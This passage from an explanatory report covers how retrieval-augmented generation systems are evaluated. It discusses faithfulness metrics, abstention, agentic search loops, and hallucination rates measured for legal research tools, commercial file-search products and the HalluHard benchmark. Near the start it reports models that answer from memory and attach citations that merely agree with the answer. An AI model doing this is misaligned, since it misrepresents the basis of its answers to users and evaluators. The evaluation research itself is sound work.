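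The control also showed that a high citation rate can be misleading. When the researchers altered documents that the answer already cited elsewhere, and counted any citation of them, the rate was 79% to 90%. The rate was 100% without the copied words, because the researchers had chosen only documents that the model cited.

Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, tested more directly for answers from memory. They changed a date or other value throughout the passages and asked again. A model that still gave the original value must have remembered it. Among the claims they could classify, the share from memory ranged from 1.2% for the smallest Qwen2.5 model to 15.7% for Llama-3.1-8B. For Qwen2.5-7B, the share rose from 4.6% when they moved dates by two to five years to 16.3% when they moved them by more than a century. The four larger models attached citations to between 89%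 and 100% of the remembered claims.

An entailment model could not tell remembered claims from those based on the passages. In this experiment, the edited passages contradicted the remembered value, so a perfect judge would have caught the error. Abbas and colleagues think the failure is unavoidable, because a model that answers from memory picks a citation that agrees with its answer, but their reasoning applies only when the passages are intact.

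### Common knowledge, arithmetic and inference

Even a perfect judge needs a rule for what counts as support. Take the two *Parasite* passages, which name Bong Joon-ho as the director and give 1969 as his birth year. A response might add any of these sentences:

| Added sentence | What the reader has to supply |
|---|---|
| *Parasite* is a film | Common knowledge |
| Bong Joon-ho turned 50 in 2019 | Subtraction |
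| Bong Joon-ho directed no films in the 1970s | An inference from his age |

Careful annotators could disagree about all three. Under GaRAGe's instructions, the judge must not use knowledge of the world "unless it is truly trivial", and must treat a sentence as unsupported unless the evidence is indisputable. The judge may combine several excerpts, and opinions, greetings, questions and disclaimers need no support. The instructions have no rule for arithmetic, although about 31% of the questions require reasoning about or processing the retrieved information.

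Other tests use different standards for what counts as support. Joren and colleagues allow some basic knowledge of geography. In RAGuard, a document counts as supporting if it leads GPT-4 to the right verdict, even if it offers only hints.

A judge that allows arithmetic on numbers from the documents must also check the calculation. *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (2025) describes a model that incorrectly added two numbers from the documents. Checking only that both numbers appear in the documents would not reveal the mistake.

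These decisions have large effects if one unsupported sentence fails a whole response. A separate check of 300 answers in GaRAGe, written by professionals told to use only the supplied passages, found support in at least one passage for 97% of the 2,340 claims. Some of the remaining claims, about 70, may have needed two passages together. If each was in a different answer, an all-or-nothing test would fail 23% of the answers.

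### Answering with Faithfulness

*Generate but Verify* (Filice, Haramaty and colleagues, 2025) defines faithfulness relative to the question. In its task, Answering with Faithfulness, a system receives a question $q$ and passages, and returns an answer $a$ and a prediction $v$, which is 1 if the system predicts that the answer is faithful and 0 otherwise. The true value, $V$, is 1 only if the passages support the statement "the answer to $q$ is $a$". Robert Lincoln's birth date is therefore not a faithful answer to a question about his father, even though the passage contains it.

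Two scores then measure the answer and the prediction together:

$$\text{Precision} = \frac{\sum_i v_i V_i}{\sum_i v_i} \qquad \text{Recall} = \frac{\sum_i v_i V_i}{\text{number of questions with sufficient passages}}$$

Suppose 80 of 100 questions come with passages sufficient to answer them, and a system marks 70 of its answers as reliable, of which 56 are faithful. Its precision is 56/70, or 80%, and its recall is 56/80, or 70%. Marking an unfaithful answer as reliable lowers precision. Recall falls when the system gives an unfaithful answer despite having sufficient passages, or doesn't mark a faithful answer as reliable.

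Filice and colleagues compared several methods on Natural Questions, NoMIRACL and the biomedical question set BioASQ. The table gives F1 scores for four methods that have the model reason before it answers.

| Method | Falcon 3 3B | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3 70B | Qwen2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vouch for every answer | 61.8 | 61.9 | 66.4 | 67.7 |
| Let the model decline | 60.6 | 63.8 | 69.4 | 72.3 |
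| Check the passages before answering | 61.8 | 62.8 | 70.2 | 68.3 |
| Check the answer against the passages | 63.7 | 64.5 | 70.8 | 72.5 |

Checking the finished answer worked best on all six models tested, but it beat simply approving every answer by only 1.4 to 4.8 points. Even this comparison favors the checking methods, because the researchers reported each method's result at its best cut-off. One possible cut-off is to approve every answer, so the methods could hardly have done worse than that baseline.

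The prediction is more useful where retrieval often fails. For half of the BioASQ questions, no retrieved passage contained the answer. Replacing doubtful answers with ones the model gave without the passages improved Llama 3 70B's accuracy on BioASQ by 10.4% when the system checked the finished answer, and by 7.4% when it checked only the passages. On the other two datasets, most models gained little or nothing.

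The experiments cover only short factual questions, and assume that each has one right answer and that the passages are accurate. An answer counts as faithful only if it matches the reference answer and the passages support that reference. The answer "Mars" would therefore count as unfaithful even if a supplied document placed the Olympics on Mars. In practice, this rule catches some false and outdated passages, but only because the score also measures correctness.

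### Which gaps a combination closes

| Fault | What detects it | What the evaluator needs |
|---|---|---|
| The answer depends on an irrelevant passage | Relevance-aware factuality, or a check tied to the question | Passage labels, or a short factual question |
| The passage is outdated or false | A test of correctness | A reference answer that is still right |
| The response omits an important fact | A check for each required fact | A list of those facts |
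| The model answered from memory and cited a matching passage | Editing the passages and asking again | A second run, and a value to change |

On a fixed test set, combining measures can close the first three gaps, except for the judge's mistakes. The cost is manageable. GaRAGe's annotation firm quoted $9.65 per question, or about $23,000 for the whole set, though the answers to questions on fast-changing topics will go out of date.

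Leaving out one of the measures can change which system looks best. *DS@GT ARC at LongEval* reports that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 answered mostly from memory but scored higher on the competition's official leaderboard than the paper's own more constrained pipeline.

A deployed system has no reference answers or relevance labels, but it can still check whether the passages support an answer to the user's question. This check should catch many irrelevant passages when the question is short and factual. Recorded expiry dates would help the system identify outdated documents, but not false ones.

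Answers from memory are also hard to detect when a model is in use. Abbas and colleagues compared ten ways to detect them without asking the question again. The best kind works like Bouke's probability gap but uses only the disputed word. It reached an average AUC of 0.79, which they consider too inaccurate to act on.

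## Failure rates in products that search before answering

In most of the experiments so far, the model received its passages once and then answered. Many current products instead let the model run its own searches, which researchers call agentic RAG. The model has to judge relevance after every search, and its conclusions at each step become part of its input at the next.

### How an early mistake reaches the answer

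Mishra, Niroula and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of agentic RAG, describe the process as a loop. The model keeps a working memory $M_t$, which starts with the user's question. At each step it reads the memory and then searches, writes an intermediate conclusion, uses some other tool, or stops and answers. A search adds the returned text $o_t$ to the memory, and a reasoning step adds the conclusion $c_t$:

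$$M_{t+1} = M_t \cup \{o_t\} \qquad \text{or} \qquad M_{t+1} = M_t \cup \{c_t\}$$

Both kinds of text go into the same memory, and nothing in the formulas marks a conclusion as less reliable than a document.

A model asked when the director of *Parasite* was born might first retrieve a page about a 1982 American horror film of the same name, directed by Charles Band. If it treats that page as relevant, it will look up Band's birth date, find a page that gives 1951 and answer "1951". The second search worked correctly, and the retrieved pages support both facts behind the answer. The only mistake was judging the first page relevant, and a faithfulness check on the response could easily miss it.

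More steps mean more chances for such a mistake. A model that judges each set of results correctly 95% of the time will get through five steps without an error only 77% of the time. But real models can recover from errors. A later page might mention Bong Joon-ho and prompt a new search, whereas a system that searches once has to work with whatever it found. Whether extra steps help therefore depends on the model and the document collection. Extra steps mostly did not help in the *Minecraft* experiments by Thakur and colleagues.

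Tests of finished products mostly measure the final response, so they can show how often a product fails but rarely which step caused the failure.

### Legal research tools in 2024

Companies that sell legal research software have promoted RAG as a solution to hallucination. The preprint *Hallucination-Free?* (2024) quotes claims by Casetext about "eliminating" hallucinations and by LexisNexis about "hallucination-free" legal citations. According to Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), the providers had offered no hard evidence for such claims and had not precisely defined "hallucination".

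In the published version of that study, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) tested three products: Lexis+ AI from LexisNexis, and Westlaw AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI from Thomson Reuters. They asked each product more than 200 legal questions, including some from bar exams and some about changes in the law, and graded the responses by hand. They registered their plan in advance, which makes it harder to adjust a test to suit its results.

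A response counted as a hallucination if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support the statement attached to it. This definition covers both correctness and faithfulness to the cited documents. An answer that presented the overruled *Chevron* doctrine as current law would count as a hallucination even if it matched the retrieved passage word for word, while a true statement with no citation would not.

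In a test of about 200 questions, Lexis+ AI hallucinated on 17% and Westlaw AI-Assisted Research on 33%, with Ask Practical Law AI also within that range. GPT-4, a general-purpose model, hallucinated on 43%. Each rate has a sampling error of roughly 5 to 7 points either way, so the difference between Lexis+ AI and Westlaw is unlikely to be chance. The evidence that Westlaw did better than GPT-4 is much weaker.

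The article appeared in 2025 but tested product versions from May 2024, according to *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026), published in the online legal magazine LLRX. Another LLRX article, *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026), advises caution in applying the results to 2026. It also reports that in April 2026 a federal appeals court found errors in a brief that a lawyer had prepared, apparently after August 2025, with Westlaw's CoCounsel. Newer tools can therefore still be involved in such errors, but a single brief doesn't show how often this happens.

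### Three commercial systems in August 2026

Do Rosario, Younes and Pires (2026), in *Why RAGs Hallucinate*, compared three newer products on a fixed collection of documents: CustomGPT.ai's product, running Claude Sonnet 4.6; OpenAI's file search, running GPT-5.4; and Google's File Search, running Gemini 3 Flash. Reasoning was off or at its lowest setting in all three. All three researchers work for CustomGPT.ai.

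The researchers collected one web page for each of 1,000 short factual questions. Eighteen of the pages turned out not to contain the answer, and the researchers kept those questions to see whether the products would decline to answer. Every product received the same 1,000 pages and answered each question three times.

| Product | Right when it answered | Answered with the answer missing | Declined with the answer present | Average rate of right behaviour |
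|---|---|---|---|---|
| CustomGPT.ai | 97.5% | 16.7% | 9.8% | 87% |
| OpenAI | 98.0% | 22.2% | 1.9% | 88% |
| Google | 97.0% | 98.1% | under 0.2% | 51% |

(The last two columns are calculated from the published figures. The average gives equal weight to the two kinds of question, as in the earlier abstention tables.)

The products were almost equally accurate when they answered, but Google's answered almost every question. Its average of 51% is about what a program that always answered would score. It also had the highest plain accuracy, with 96.8% of all answers right, compared with 94.8% for OpenAI and 86.6% for CustomGPT.ai. When the researchers deducted 4 points for each wrong answer and counted any answer to the 18 questions as wrong, OpenAI came first.

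Many of the unsupported answers were true. Google's product answered in 53 of the 54 trials where the answer was missing, and was right in 33 of them. The questions concerned public facts, which a model may well have learned in training. The researchers suspect that the same behaviour would produce made-up answers about a collection of contracts or medical records, but they did not test such a collection.

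The instructions also differed. OpenAI's and Google's products each received a message telling them to rely on the documents and giving them wording for declining to answer, though Google's product almost never followed the instruction to decline. CustomGPT.ai's product does not accept such a message with each request, and the researchers discovered after the test that it had never received that instruction. It still declined most often, which if anything makes its result more impressive, but the test did not compare the products under equal conditions.

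With only 18 questions, the rates for CustomGPT.ai and OpenAI amount to about three and four questions, respectively. Repeating each question three times adds little information, because a product tends to treat the same question the same way. If we count questions instead of trials, the plausible range for CustomGPT.ai's 16.7% is about 6% to 39%. The study can't show which of those two products has the lower rate, but the difference between them and Google's product is far too large to be chance.

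The paper treats the answers to 18 questions as absent from the whole collection, but some may have been present. It describes finding that the page collected for each question lacked the answer, and one of the other 999 pages could still contain it.

Much of the difference between the products may come from the search software rather than the language model. In the logs, CustomGPT.ai's search had returned no citations in 258 of the 289 cases where the product declined a question that the pages did answer. Google's search returned passages for practically every question. An empty search result gives the model a clear signal to decline, much like the "nothing reliable found" message that Chandradevan and colleagues tested, but the search sometimes returns nothing even when the pages contain the answer.

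The researchers also report that nearly all the wrong answers to the other 982 questions had retrieved passages attached, and conclude that the products were mostly answering from passages that did not settle the question. This is plausible, but the logs are weak evidence for it. Google's search may attach passages to every answer, right or wrong, and a model could also have misread a passage that did contain the answer.

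Three judge models graded the answers, and all three agreed on 98.9% of them. But they compared each answer only with the reference answer, so the figures of 97% to 98% measure correctness, not faithfulness.

### HalluHard and its citations

*HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) tests whether cited sources support what a model attributes to them. The benchmark has 950 opening questions, with 250 each on law, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. A second language model reads the conversation and writes two follow-up questions, so each conversation has three turns. Every question comes with an instruction to cite sources for factual claims.

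Outside programming, the software checks the responses as follows:

1. A language model extracts individual claims together with the sources cited for them.
2. It searches the web for each claim, up to five times, and stops when it has enough evidence.
3. It fetches the full text of the most promising sources, including PDFs, and keeps the most relevant parts, up to about 1,500 words.
4. A judge model decides whether the cited source exists and whether it supports the claim.

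A claim counts as a hallucination if it fails either part of the last step. In one example, a model cites the SimpleQA paper for the claim that this set of factual questions covers "time-sensitive knowledge". The paper exists, but it says the questions must have answers that do not change over time. A checker that only looked for the paper would have accepted the claim.

For programming, the judge reads the whole response and fails it if it contains any invented package, import or function call.

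The researchers ran two models with and without web search. The table gives the share of claims that failed, or of responses for programming.

| Subject | GPT-5.2 (thinking) | With search | Claude Opus 4.5 | With search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 33.5% | 35.6% | 44.8% | 33.0% |
| Research papers | 75.3% | 52.6% | 84.0% | 29.6% |
| Medical guidelines | 74.0% | 48.8% | 85.6% | 29.2% |
| Programming | 32.2% | 15.8% | 25.7% | 29.0% |
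| Average | 53.8% | 38.2% | 60.0% | 30.2% |

Search lowered the failure rate in six of the eight comparisons, often by a lot. In the other two, the rate rose by 2.1 points for GPT-5.2 on law and by 3.3 points for Opus on programming. Each figure is based on at most 1,500 claims or 600 responses, so both increases could be due to chance. The rise for GPT-5.2 is also small compared with the effect of reasoning time, which moved its failure rate on legal questions between 25.7% and 46.4%. These results are therefore not good evidence that search makes either model worse.

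HalluHard's website, *Hallucination Benchmark Leaderboard*, lists both models at about 30% with search. That matches the table for Opus but is too low for GPT-5.2, whose average is 38.2%. Both models have successors, so these figures describe the start of 2026.

Most of the failures that remained with search were claims that the cited source did not support, rather than invented sources. On the research questions, search cut the share of GPT-5.2's claims with a bad reference from 28.1% to 6.4%, but 51.6% of its claims still lacked support in the cited source. For Opus, bad references fell from 38.6% to 7.0% and unsupported content from 83.9% to 29.5%. Fan and colleagues point out that many papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models could not open from the links they found. A model that has seen only a search result's summary can cite the right paper but guess at the details.

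Opus's advantage may also come partly from its choice of sources. It cited encyclopedias more often, while GPT-5.2 more often cited research papers, whose details are harder to get right. The test does not show which model would be more accurate if both used the same papers.

The conversations also provide some evidence that mistakes carry over. Failure rates rose in later turns on the three subjects that require citations, and 3% to 20% of the incorrect references from the first turn appeared again later. In programming, failures became less common as the conversation went on, perhaps because the follow-up questions were narrower. A repeated reference does not show that the first error caused the second, because the model might have produced the same reference in a fresh conversation.

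Two postgraduate students checked the judge on about 120 claims from ten responses. The judge agreed with their shared verdict on whether the source supported the claim 87.9% of the time, and the students had agreed with each other 92.5% of the time. That is good for such a difficult task, but all ten responses were about research papers, so the check is weak evidence of how accurate the judge is in law or medicine.

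### Newer models

Results for later models depend heavily on the kind of test. In *HALC-Bench*, a test by the analyst firm AIMultiple updated in August 2026, Dilmegani asks models for a figure that the supplied document does not contain. GPT-5.5 scored 98.1%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 96.6% and Claude Opus 4.8 81.4% over 204 questions. Claude Fable 5 scored 100%, but it ran as an agent, so its score isn't directly comparable. A model that declined to answer anything would also do well on such questions.

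These scores are far above Claude Opus 5.5's abstention rate of at most 21.4% in the search experiment by Chandradevan and colleagues. The difference may be due mainly to the questions rather than the model. Many of the questions in that experiment ask for well-known facts, so a model can offer an answer from memory. A model is less likely to remember a figure that a particular document never gave.

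Developers publish their own rates when they release models, and these can change quickly. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) compared archived copies of OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra. The model's listed hallucination rate dropped from 4.2% to 2% in a few hours, and the rate for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, dropped from 12.2% to 9.4%. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers were its best estimate of the models' performance.

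Whether the correct figure is 4.2% or 2%, it cannot be used as a failure rate on retrieved documents unless we know whether the model could search and what graders checked its answers against. If the model could not search, the test measured unaided recall. In the comparison by Do Rosario and colleagues, GPT-5.4 without documents was right on only 34.0% of the questions it attempted, while OpenAI's product, which uses the same model with documents, was right on 98.0%.

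### Why the rates do not form a ranking

The studies count different failures and divide by different totals:

| Study | What counts as a failure | Share of what |
|---|---|---|
| Magesh and colleagues | A false statement, or a citation that does not support its claim | Responses to legal questions |
| Do Rosario and colleagues | Any answer, even a true one | Trials in which the collection lacks the answer |
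| Fan and colleagues | A claim whose source does not exist or does not support it | Sampled claims, or whole responses for programming |

Westlaw's 33% failure rate in 2024 isn't directly comparable to Opus 4.5's 33.0% on HalluHard's legal questions, even though most of those questions came from Magesh and colleagues. Westlaw's figure is a share of responses, while Opus 4.5's is a share of claims, with up to five sampled from each response. If each claim had an independent 33% chance of failing, about 86% of responses with five claims would contain at least one failure. If failures cluster in the same responses, that share could be as low as 33%. The published rate doesn't show which case is closer, so it can't be converted into a share of responses.

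HalluHard's own averages mix the two units, because they combine shares of claims on three subjects with a share of responses on the fourth.

The choice of questions matters as much. The 98.1% for Google's product comes from 18 questions that it should have declined to answer, and a company whose documents answer nearly everything would rarely see that failure. HalluHard deliberately uses hard questions. Neither rate predicts how often an ordinary user will get a bad answer.

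A model's hallucination rate can rise from one version of a leaderboard to the next even if the model hasn't changed. Vectara, which has ranked models by how faithfully they summarise supplied documents, replaced its original documents because the leading models' scores had bunched together. It has also changed how it judges responses. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* describes a newer ranking that gives the judge model examples of hallucinations marked by people. Google also replaced the judges for FACTS Grounding, which could likewise raise an unchanged model's score.
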